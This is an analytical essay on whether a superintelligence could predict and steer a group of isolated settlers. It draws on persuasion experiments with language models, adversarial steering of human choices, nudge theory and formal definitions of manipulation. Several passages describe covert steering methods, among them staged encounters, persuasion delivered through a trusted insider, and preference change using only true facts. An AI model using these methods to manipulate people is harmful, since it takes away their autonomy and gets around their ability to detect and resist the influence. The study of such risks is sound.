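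Some forecasts remain correct even after everyone hears them. Suppose the superintelligence announces how many of the 150 settlers will leave next spring, and a high number makes some of them more determined to stay. If the number who leave is always 120 minus half the number announced, a forecast of 100 would be wrong, because only 70 would leave, but a forecast of 80 would be right, because 120 − 40 = 80. No announced forecast can be right for the box, because it has only two colours and always flashes the one that wasn't forecast. A forecast that stays correct is more likely to exist for a group, because many totals are possible and the group's response usually changes gradually with the number announced.

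A person who always does the opposite of what is predicted is easy to steer. If a box always flashes the opposite colour to the one it is told, anyone can make it flash red by telling it "green". Likewise, if a settler defied every forecast, the superintelligence could send them south by announcing that they would go north. To avoid this, the settler would have to defy some announcements and ignore others in a way the superintelligence could not predict, which would again require something random, such as a coin toss.

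### A proof of what you will do

The forum post *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* takes the same dispute to a more extreme case, in which a superintelligence shows you a formal proof, which you can check, that you will take a certain action. The post argues that you can ignore the proof and do something else. If you are the sort of person who would, no correct proof of that kind could ever reach you, so the situation will never happen. On this view, your decisions control which proofs about you can be correct.

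One commenter replies that a proof of what you will do is just another thing that happens to you. Suppose your action is a function *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, …) of everything you encounter, and let *a* be a proof that you will do A. *f* may equal A for some values of *b*, *c* and the rest, but not necessarily for all of them. A superintelligence that could arrange those other circumstances might therefore make you do A. The proof would seem to have compelled you, even though the other circumstances were much of the cause.

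Another commenter thinks a superintelligence forced to show you a proof would search for a self-consistent one, meaning a proof P that you will do A when shown P, where seeing P does lead you to do A. Whether one exists depends on what you are like. It is easy to imagine one showing that you will drink some water today, since most people would shrug and drink when they were thirsty. But no amount of intelligence could find one for somebody who would defy every proof whatever the consequences, because none exists, just as there is no correct announcement to make to the box.

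But the same commenter asks why a superintelligence would show you the proof at all, when it could keep the proof to itself and tell you whatever would lead you to the choice it wanted. The original author replies, in part, that a decision remains yours even when something else foresees it, but that is a separate question from whether anyone can foresee it. Refusing to obey proofs is a reasonable policy for the settlers and has little downside, but it protects them only from a superintelligence foolish or honest enough to show them the proof.

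Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that a superhuman general AI cannot exist if a rational human can read its code, always chooses the best response to its strategy, and has a mind that the AI cannot predict. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue, which increases the total prize, or stop, which ends the game. An AI that nearly always stopped at once would earn less than ordinary people do in experiments, so a superhuman AI must sometimes continue. The human reads the AI's plan in its code, stops at the most profitable moment, and ends up with more than the AI.

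The third condition assumes what the settlers would want to prove. Ismail acknowledges that without it the AI might predict the human's choice, respond to it and win, and then the theorem would not hold. The settlers would also fail the first condition, because they would have to read and understand the code of a superintelligence that has every reason to hide it, and they would have to do so in a valley where they have given up computers.

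## From predicting people to steering them

Predicting what the settlers will do does not control them, but a commenter on *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* explains how prediction can lead to control. If you can predict how an outcome depends on its inputs, work back from the outcome you want to the inputs that would produce it, and choose some of those inputs, you can determine the outcome as far as those inputs allow. The commenter compares this to boiling water in a kettle, where whoever lights the gas controls whether the water boils without having to follow the currents inside.

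### Working backwards from a choice

Suppose a settler decides each autumn whether to sell barley to a passing trader. The decision is a function *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*), where *a* is the trader's offer, *b* is the weather that week and *c* is what a neighbour did the day before. To predict the decision, the superintelligence puts in the values it expects. To steer it, the superintelligence searches for values that make *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = A, where A is the decision it wants.

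The superintelligence may control only the offer. If it has to fix the offer months ahead, it needs one that works for every likely combination of weather and neighbour. If the trader can look at the sky and talk to the neighbour before naming a price, it can use a different offer for each combination, and those are much easier to find than one that works for all of them.

The inference fails if no available input produces A. For example, the settler might refuse to sell seed barley at any price. The commenter who described people as functions expects such refusals to be rare. The commenter thinks that with a wider range of interventions and more time, guaranteed outcomes become possible for more people, and eventually for essentially everyone, without anything as drastic as altering their brains. The commenter offers no evidence for this.

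The inference also fails if the model of *f* is wrong, and the search makes this worse because it favours inputs whose effects the model overestimates. Suppose the superintelligence can choose among 1,000 leaflets. Their true chances of working average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The leaflet with the highest estimate will have an estimated chance of about 86 per cent but a true chance of about 57 per cent. The best leaflet has a true chance of about 66 per cent. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the superintelligence would usually pick a leaflet nearly that good.

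Finally, a perfect leaflet is useless if nobody delivers it. This is the obstacle that the settlers can do most to create.

### Steering with a model of the chooser

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to steer people's choices in a very simple task. A participant chooses between two options 100 times. After each choice, the participant sees whether it earned a reward, but not what the other option would have earned. Competitors try to get people to choose one target option as often as possible, but they must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. Even so, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to schedule the rewards in advance.

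Before testing people, Dan and Loewenstein simulated a chooser that followed Q-learning, a standard model in which people estimate each option's payoff from experience and tend to pick the better one. When the target option's rewards came first and the other option's came last, the chooser picked the target 55 per cent of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64 per cent, and a program that adapted to each choice raised it to 70 per cent. When they optimised for the wrong model, the fixed schedule achieved 53 per cent and the adaptive program 52 per cent, both worse than the simple rule of ordering the rewards.

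Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, steered real people's choices in the same task. They trained one neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people, then trained a second to steer the first towards a target. When they used the second network on 157 new people, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the simulated chooser, which chose it 76.4 per cent of the time.

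The network steered people mainly by hiding rewards. It rewarded the target option until a person had settled on it. It then assigned the rewards it had to give the other option when the person was unlikely to choose that option, so the person never saw most of them.

In a second task, people played ten rounds of a trust game. They received 20 units of money each round and could give some to the network. The experimenters tripled the gift, and the network chose how much to return. A version trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to make the person's and the network's earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them, so the same method can be used for different aims.

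The competition tested 3,521 people. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the winners of its adaptive track reports that their program got people to choose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The winners had noticed that colleagues who tried the task kept saying they had worked out its logic, so they rewarded the target in a pattern people could follow and made the pattern less predictable when someone switched away. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) presents this as support for using general psychological principles.

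Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) describes the competition as a victory for mathematical models, because a schedule based on a model called CATIE beat all the others, including those based on intuition. The two accounts are compatible if CATIE won among the fixed schedules. Either way, the winners of the adaptive track relied on a tendency that most people share and needed no detailed model of each person.

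A rate of 70 per cent is far from control, since it means only 20 more target choices in every 100 than an even split. However, the rules were designed to make steering difficult by giving both options the same number of rewards. A superintelligence that wanted a settler to sell barley could have the trader pay more. But the participants were choosing for tiny payments and had no reason to resist, whereas a settler who suspected the trader might refuse a very good price.

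### Persuasion by conversation

The largest persuasion experiments use words instead of rewards. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, the models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

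One of their training methods was a small-scale version of predicting, working backwards and selecting. A model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the reply predicted to change it most. This increased the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points, but increased the effect of leading commercial models by only about 0.6 points.

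Telling the models about a person's views and background helped even less, adding only 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Good models of the person being persuaded have therefore made little difference to political persuasion so far. But Hackenburg and Tappin's team gave the AI models at most a person's opinion, a short explanation of it and nine background facts, far less than a superintelligence could learn from years of messages.

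Votes are harder to change than opinions on issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A short conversation with a chatbot moved support for a candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. The chatbot's effect reached double figures for a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

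By 2026, AI could beat expert human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, most of which were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead over them, in points |
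|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A superintelligence that had to persuade a settler through a few sentences from a trader would lose this advantage, although it might have others.

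The AI was also better at getting people to act. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But a conversation that changes someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the two effects. Instructing a model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to change behaviour.

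Covert persuasion had much less effect in a recent field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant tried to slip material about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, into its conversations with people. The researchers estimate that this would change the vote on the proposal by 1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. A single open attempt at persuasion had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of a group to about the 64th.

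One reason for the difference may be that the assistant had few opportunities. Only 1.8 per cent of conversations were about economic problems, and 4.5 per cent were about everyday money and work. The researchers also consider whether the model and its instructions explain the difference. A superintelligence could presumably write a better covert argument, but it would still need a conversation where it could use it.

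### How much stronger persuasion could become

In the 2025 experiments, opinions moved about 1.6 points further for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. If that trend continued, raising the effect from 10 points to 50 would take 25 tenfold increases. Making today's models larger is therefore very unlikely to make them irresistibly persuasive.

Better training might achieve more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI changed the training that follows the initial stage. If the trend for size held, an equal gain from size would take more than a hundred times the computing power. A superintelligence might also discover methods that neither today's models nor their human opponents use. None of these experiments measured the upper limit of persuasion.

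They also tested an unusual kind of persuasion, in which strangers exchanged text for a few minutes about issues on which many people may never have formed a firm opinion. A settler who has sold a house to move to the valley would probably be harder to persuade to leave. But human manipulators often work for months, build trust and choose victims carefully. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes conversations held over four weeks, points out that researchers have mostly studied the immediate effect of a single exposure.

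People sometimes join cults or give all their savings to swindlers. This shows that some sequences of events can lead some people to drastic decisions, but not that such a sequence exists for every person and every decision. A swindler can approach thousands of people and pursue only the few who respond, whereas a superintelligence that needed one particular settler would have to succeed with that settler.

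Suspicion offers some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the AI was biased. The settlers would presumably distrust anything they knew came from a superintelligence, but they might not know the source. In the comparison with human experts, the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

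### Arranging circumstances

A superintelligence could steer the settlers even if they refused to discuss anything with strangers. In the thread on deciding what you'll do, a commenter imagines one that wants to help somebody find a spouse. It hacks a driverless taxi to gently bump that person's car when they and the taxi's passenger are both single and in the mood to meet someone. The couple might never suspect that anyone had introduced them. The commenter compares the arranged bump to a friend seating two people together at a dinner party.

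To arrange the meeting, the superintelligence must know both people's routes, control the taxi, and predict that they will talk instead of just exchanging insurance details. The bump itself doesn't make them fall in love. If each such meeting had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to a marriage, one attempt would probably fail, but 45 attempts with different suitable people would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The superintelligence could arrange 45 meetings within a year in a city, but a settler who went to town twice a year would take more than 22 years to have that many.

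The valley has no taxis, but people still pass through it. The superintelligence could send a lonely beekeeper up the wrong road, or arrange for the only room a settler can find in town to be next to an old friend who wants them to come home. Neither requires a false statement. Like the rewards in the choice experiments, such events could change what people do without giving them an argument to reject.

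A superintelligence might also try to change what people perceive. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that small changes to a picture, designed to fool image-recognition software, also influenced how people classified it. The effect was far smaller on people than on machines, so this is weak evidence that pictures could be used to steer anyone.

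The settlers could try to detect arranged events by keeping records. Suppose two strangers turn up each year on average, independently of one another. The chance of six or more in a given year would be about 1.7 per cent, so such a year would be suspicious. A careful superintelligence could avoid suspicion by leaving the number at two and choosing which two strangers got lost. The settlers would then have to notice that their visitors were unusually well suited to them, which is much harder to measure.

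### Why a group is both harder and easier to steer

In a group, more people might notice that something is wrong. Hackenburg and Tappin's team estimated that the most persuasive AI would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate. Suppose each settler has an independent 5 per cent chance of recognising a particular false claim. At a meeting of 30 settlers, there is about a 79 per cent chance that at least one will recognise it. This protects them only against falsehoods, since a persuader could choose true facts that all support the same conclusion.

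The superintelligence's chances also depend on how many people it needs to persuade. Suppose each of the 150 settlers independently has a 2 per cent chance of giving in to a stranger's persuasion. The chance that a majority give in is practically zero, but the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. Requiring majority approval would therefore protect the settlers' joint decisions very well, but it would do little to stop one person from revealing where the medicine is kept or bringing a radio back from town.

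That person can also influence the rest from inside. In the 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people an audience already knows and trusts, and they cite evidence that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. A superintelligence could get around this by persuading one settler and letting that settler persuade their neighbours.

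Whether the idea spreads depends on how many others each convert persuades. If the average is 0.8, the chain usually dies out, and one initial convert leads to about five in total, including the first. If the average is 1.5 and the idea takes hold, in the simplest epidemic model it eventually reaches about 58 per cent of the group, or 87 settlers, which would be enough to win a vote. Neighbours who question one another can bring the average below 1, while a leader whom everyone trusts could push it well above 1.

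These calculations treat the settlers as more independent than they would be. The persuasion experiments tested people one at a time, so they do not show whether living together would make the settlers easier or harder to steer.

### A single push and continuing control

The choice experiments give some idea of what continued observation adds. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, adapting to each choice raised the success rate from 64 to 70 per cent, and the best adaptive program in the competition beat the fixed schedules by a similar amount. Dezfouli and colleagues also tested a program that could not see how people responded. In a task where people had to press a key for common symbols but not for rare ones, the program rearranged the symbols to cause mistakes, and average errors over 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7.

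The advantage of closed-loop steering should grow over longer periods, because unexpected events have more time to undo a push, especially if the settlers' behaviour is chaotic. For example, if the superintelligence arranges for a settler to meet a possible spouse and the two later quarrel, it can arrange a reconciliation or introduce somebody else only if it is still watching.

A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argues that people can counteract an outsider's push with much less intelligence than the outsider has, if they observe and correct their own situation more often than it does. Suppose the superintelligence secretly diverts the valley's stream once a year. The settlers live beside the stream, so they notice within a day and dig it back to its old course within a week. They would lose this advantage if the superintelligence could divert the water again every night.

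The same commenter mentions an important exception, which is that a single intervention could have a lasting effect if it started something that repaired itself. For example, a visitor might convince the settlers that one variety of barley is dangerous, and they might then teach this to their children every winter and correct anyone who doubts it. The superintelligence would no longer need to watch, because the settlers would be doing the closed-loop steering themselves.

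### Whether a retreat would clear the influence

A participant in the same discussion suggests that a weak superintelligence might be unable to steer someone into a new way of thinking that lasts. If chaos in the person's mind forced the AI to keep intervening, the person could shed its influence by retreating into nature. The participant does not claim that this would limit the damage a destructive AI could do.

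The persuasion experiments allow a rough test of how long the effects last. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in Lin's election experiment. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over 5 to 10 months, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. The AI's effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

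Most of the influence of one conversation therefore fades within a year, which supports the case for a retreat. But the fading appears to slow down. If 40 per cent survived each month, only about one part in 10,000 would remain after ten months, yet in the 2026 study about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that waiting longer may not remove the rest quickly.

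The participants in these studies went home to newspapers, friends and opposing arguments, some of which may have helped to undo the AI's influence. The settlers would leave much of that behind. A belief that they all brought into the valley might fade more slowly, because nobody would arrive to challenge it.

Occasional contact could also renew the influence. Suppose each trip to town shifts a settler's opinion by 10 points, and that successive shifts add up. If 40 per cent of the total remains after a month, monthly trips will eventually keep the opinion between 16.7 points from where it started, just after a trip, and 6.7 points, just before the next. If one seventh remains after a year, the range for yearly trips will be 11.7 to 1.7 points. Nobody has established that repeated shifts add up like this, and the eight-week experiment with covert persuasion gives some reason to doubt it.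 Even if they don't, rarer trips would give the superintelligence fewer chances to correct its course.

Some effects outlast the influence that caused them. If a conversation persuades a settler to sell the family farm, the farm stays sold after the settler forgets the argument. A marriage, a child or a large debt can last even longer. A retreat would give the settlers time to reconsider their beliefs, but they would have to do so in circumstances shaped by their earlier choices.

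## The argument that guidance cannot be avoided

All the steering described so far requires the superintelligence to do something, such as send a trader or choose a leaflet. The argument that guidance cannot be avoided applies even if the superintelligence leaves the settlers alone.

### Choosing to do nothing

The argument has two premises:

1. The superintelligence foresees how each of its options, including doing nothing, would affect the settlers.
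2. It has to take one of those options.

If both are true, the superintelligence chooses among the settlers' futures whatever it does. Suppose it foresees that they will quarrel over their only plough and abandon the valley in the third year, but that they will stay if a trader brings them a second one. It can send the trader or not, and either way it decides whether the village survives.

The second premise is hard to deny, because doing nothing counts as an option. The first is much more demanding. The forecasts have to differ from one option to another, or there is nothing to choose. For any outcome, the most that the superintelligence's choice can change is

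(highest chance of the outcome under any option) − (lowest chance under any option),

where both chances come from its own forecasts. If it expects a 23 per cent chance that the settlers will leave whatever it does, the difference is zero. If it expects 20 per cent without the trader and 26 per cent with the trader, and has no other options, the difference is 6 percentage points. For settlers who had broken contact, the difference might be close to zero for who marries whom. But it would be close to 100 points for whether they survive, if the superintelligence could burn the whole mountain range.

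A superintelligence also foresees only what it has calculated. If it could work out the effect of a second plough but never has, it does not foresee that effect. It could even decide not to model the settlers at all, and it would then foresee the effects of that decision only in general terms. It would know that it was leaving the settlers to themselves, but not that this would lead to a quarrel in the third year.

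### The cafeteria manager

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about "nudges", which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any option or changing what it costs. In their best-known example, Carolyn runs the food services for a group of schools. Pupils tend to take the food they notice most easily, and Carolyn has to put the food somewhere, so wherever she puts it will influence what they take. In *Nudges, Agency, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) adds that people always exercise their agency within some arrangement of options.

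The usual reply is that being influenced by an arrangement is different from being influenced by a person. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who argue that an unplanned arrangement might affect people as strongly as a planned one, but only deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another. Carolyn can't stop the counter from influencing pupils, but she can refuse to arrange it for that purpose.

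*The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (Ivanković and Moles, 2025) argues that this reply fails when the person in charge can predict well enough. In its version, Carolyn manages one cafeteria and knows roughly what customers will choose under every layout, including the existing one. When a customer accuses her of manipulation, she answers that she had to pick some layout and would have known its effects whichever she picked. Her colleague Bill knows the effects of only one layout and could have avoided using it, so he does not have this excuse.

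Ivanković and Moles then imagine that Carolyn loses her job and her untrained replacements happen to set up nearly the same layout. James, who knows as much as Carolyn did, takes over from them and leaves the layout alone. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has exactly as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn. If they are right, doing nothing doesn't clear a superintelligence of responsibility for the settlers' quarrel.

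They also distinguish control over an environment from control over its effects on people, which requires knowing what those effects will be. A weak AI that could send the same trader to the valley would have only the first kind. A superintelligence would gain the second kind by understanding the settlers better, even if its physical powers stayed the same.

There are two ways to avoid guiding people, though neither is attractive. One is to keep experts away from the counter, just as a superintelligence could refuse to model the settlers. The other is to choose a layout at random. But some layouts would do harm, for instance by promoting iron-enriched food to people whose bodies store too much iron. Anyone who rules those out is already choosing layouts by their effects, and might as well rule out the useless ones too. A superintelligence that chose at random among its options would face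 the same problem if one of them involved letting a child die.

Ivanković and Moles treat reliable prediction as a threshold. The argument fails if the superintelligence has even one acceptable option whose effects on the settlers it can't foresee, because it could pick that option and avoid guiding them. But it would need a reason to prefer that option, and if it cared about the settlers, it would usually have a reason to avoid it.

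Schmidt's answer is that the people being nudged should control whoever nudges them. For example, you might give your partner the key to your sweet cupboard, on condition that you can have it back with a day's notice. Your partner then interferes with what you eat, but on your terms. Schmidt argues that open and democratically controlled nudging can work in the same way, and compares this kind of control to a rider who lets a horse wander but could pull on the reins. This is a reasonable answer for a government department, but a much weaker one for a superintelligence, which could influence what voters want so that they never choose to use their control.

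### The $250 gift

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky (2009) describes a case in which an AI that knows your mind and circumstances foresees that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. You then earn the same $999,750 you would have earned without the gift.

On one view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI contributed the other 0.025 per cent. On the other view, your effort made no difference, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have given you the whole million.

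The two views differ in what stays fixed when you imagine that you slacked off. In the first, the gift stays fixed, so without working you would have had only $250. In the second, the AI's policy stays fixed, so the AI would have foreseen that you wouldn't work and given you more. Yudkowsky compares this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor decides how much money to put in a box by forecasting what you will choose.

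The table shows how much you would end up with under three policies, assuming that the AI's forecasts are correct.

| You earn | AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | AI gives everyone $250 | AI gives everyone $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,250 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,250 | $2,200,000 |

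Under the top-up policy, your earnings don't change how much money you end up with until they pass a million dollars, whereas under the last policy every dollar you earn leaves you a dollar richer. The second view therefore implies that an unconditional gift 4,000 times as large constrains you less, even though it helps you more.

Yudkowsky accepts an awkward consequence of this, which is that how free you are seems to depend on the AI's private reasoning. Suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift and your earnings are the same as in the last column, but now the AI has chosen the total. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggests more simply that your freedom depends on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. That seems right, and it gives people something to check. A single gift of $250 fits either of the first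 two policies, but if the gifts grow whenever your income falls, the AI is probably topping you up.

Imperfect forecasts leave some room for effort. Suppose the AI expects you to earn *F*, which is less than its target *T*, and gives you *T* − *F* in advance. If you actually earn *E*, you end up with

*E* + (*T* − *F*) = *T* + (*E* − *F*).

The total differs from the AI's target only by the AI's forecasting error. If the AI can predict your earnings to within $1,000, you will end up within $1,000 of the target however hard you work. An AI that waited until the end of the year to see your earnings could remove that difference without forecasting.

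### Counsel and manipulation

Steven Byrnes (2026), who studies the safety of AI designed like a brain, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the better a mind can model people, the less the distinction between counsel and manipulation means to it. If he is right, people who cannot avoid guidance have less reason to hope that it will be honest. Byrnes thinks we call an action our own when its causes seem to start with our free will, and manipulated when they seem to start with someone else's. A mind that could trace our wishes back to our biology and surroundings would find no such starting point. It would see people as one more system that responds predictably to interventions, much as someone balancing rocks sees the rocks.

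An AI might sincerely want to avoid manipulation and still manipulate everyone. Byrnes points out that people who are good at influencing others usually describe what they do as inspiration or leadership. An AI that also wanted a particular outcome could gradually shift people's values towards that outcome while classifying every step as helpful advice.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that we can describe deception without mentioning free will. A deceiver tells someone something false or misleading, foreseeing that the listener will believe it and act on it to the deceiver's benefit. A better model of the listener makes deception easier to recognise. The objection succeeds for deception, but a superintelligence could also change what people want by telling them only true things. Byrnes considers several definitions that might cover such cases.

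#### Comparison with an inactive AI

The first definition compares what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms proposed it in 2024 as a stopgap that would discourage both counsel and manipulation. Byrnes objects that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replies that the rule should protect only what people value for its own sake. Under that rule, an AI could tell you that a shop is closed, even though this changes your plans, but it couldn't tell you harrowing stories about pigs to make you care more about them. Byrnes concedes that he may have overstated his objection, but he doesn't know how to build such an abstract rule into the kind of AI he studies.

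For the settlers, the harder question is what "nothing" means. If a superintelligence already runs the region's weather forecasts and post, doing nothing could mean continuing to run them or switching them off. The definition also counts the superintelligence's influence as zero whenever it gets what it wants by not acting, as it would if it wanted the village to fail, foresaw the quarrel over the plough, and waited.

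A more ambitious version compares people's wishes with what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doubts that such reflection would always reach a definite result. He also suspects that someone given infinite time might go mad.

#### Indifference to what people end up wanting

An AI could instead give people information without caring what they want afterwards. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well, but he rejects it because he wants advanced AI to explain surprising truths, especially about AI safety. He thinks nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. A commenter suggests an AI that tries to help people understand the evidence without trying to make them accept a conclusion. That would help, but the AI would still have to decide which evidence to explain first.

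Byrnes's objection is about usefulness, so it has little force for people who don't want to use the AI. The settlers haven't asked a superintelligence to explain anything. If it didn't care what they ended up wanting, they would have most of what they moved to the valley for.

#### Minimal impact

Another option is to penalise an AI for having large effects, since changing somebody's goals usually has large consequences. Byrnes rejects this because good advice can have large consequences too. A limit on impact would stop the AI from telling the settlers that their well is contaminated, since that might empty the valley, but would allow a small lie about the price of seed, which might change almost nothing.

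#### Dependence on the listener

Another commenter on Byrnes's post proposes a test that closely resembles the second view of the $250 gift. In the commenter's example, an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies adapts its arguments to each listener so that everyone ends up wanting ponies, including people who hate horses. With an honest adviser, you can't predict how the conversation will end without knowing something about the person being advised.

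The contaminated well shows that the test needs an addition. All 150 settlers might decide to move after reading a true report, so the result wouldn't depend on who read it. But it would depend on the well, because if the water had been clean, the AI would have reported that and they would have stayed. If the AI would have got them to move whatever was in the water, it was manipulating them. This version of the test stays meaningful as the AI's model improves, because a better model makes it easier to calculate what would have happened otherwise. But it requires knowing what the AI would have said in other circumstances, which the settlers would find very hard to discover.

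### Non-manipulation inside a single mind

In a reply to Byrnes, John Wentworth gives a reason to think a proper definition exists even though nobody has found it. Wentworth suggests that a general intelligence works by dividing problems into smaller ones and passing them to parts of itself. One part could often do its own job better by taking over another part. If parts did this all the time, the system could not solve complicated problems, so a working general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there may be one natural way to do this, but calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't show what that way is.

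Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out usually won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because they still have in mind that they want to look nice. Wentworth replies that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Another commenter thinks the brain mostly works on one subgoal at a time, which would make the problem easier to avoid.

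Even if Wentworth is right about how minds work, the settlers might not benefit. The parts of a mind have a reason not to corrupt one another, because doing so would make them fail at a task they share. A superintelligence might share no task with the settlers. Similarly, members of a spy agency can be honest with one another and still deceive everyone else. Wentworth's argument therefore gives some reason to think that a superintelligence would have a concept of non-manipulation, but no reason to think it would apply the concept to people.

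### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the problem mathematically. They let θ stand for everything about a person that affects how they judge an AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI follows a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and can change θ over time. It influences the person if

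P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction),

which means that the person's states of mind would probably develop differently if the AI did nothing.

In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores zero. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment breaks even after two exposures and is 100 points ahead after three, so it converts him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

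Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such an AI.

| What the AI tries to achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfy people at each moment, by their views at that moment | It makes them easier to satisfy |
| Satisfy the views they end up with | It has a free hand to change those views |
| Satisfy the views they started with | It stops them changing their minds, or pushes them into lives they come to hate |
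| Satisfy the views they would have developed without it | It can't help them improve on those views, and may still influence them badly |
| Satisfy them at each moment, without changing how their views develop | It may be able to do little or nothing |
| Satisfy them only at the next step | It still uses tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| Satisfy one privileged set of views | Somebody has to choose the set |
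| Make only changes that no possible set of their views counts as worse than inaction | It may be able to do nothing |

The last goal is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if, for every θ the person could reach, the policy's expected score is at least as high as that of inaction. Bob's two states of mind disagree completely about conspiracy theories, so the only permitted policy is to leave him alone.

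The researchers also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. For example, the AI might give Bob piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves, and many people would approve. This supports Byrnes, since a superintelligence with a perfect record of how Bob's preferences changed would still need some further standard to tell education from corruption.

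By this definition, inaction can never influence anyone. This doesn't contradict the argument that guidance is unavoidable, because the two use different criteria. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the AI makes a difference compared with doing nothing, while the unavoidability argument depends on whether the AI foresaw what would happen. James made no difference to what his customers ate, but he knew what they would eat and could have changed it.

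### Foreseeing an effect and selecting for it

The argument is weakest where it moves from foreseeing an effect to choosing it. Suppose the superintelligence is planning a railway and cares only about cost. It foresees that the cheapest route will make the valley so noisy that the settlers will leave. If it would have picked the same route after forecasting that they would stay, their departure played no part in its decision, and it guided them without steering them.

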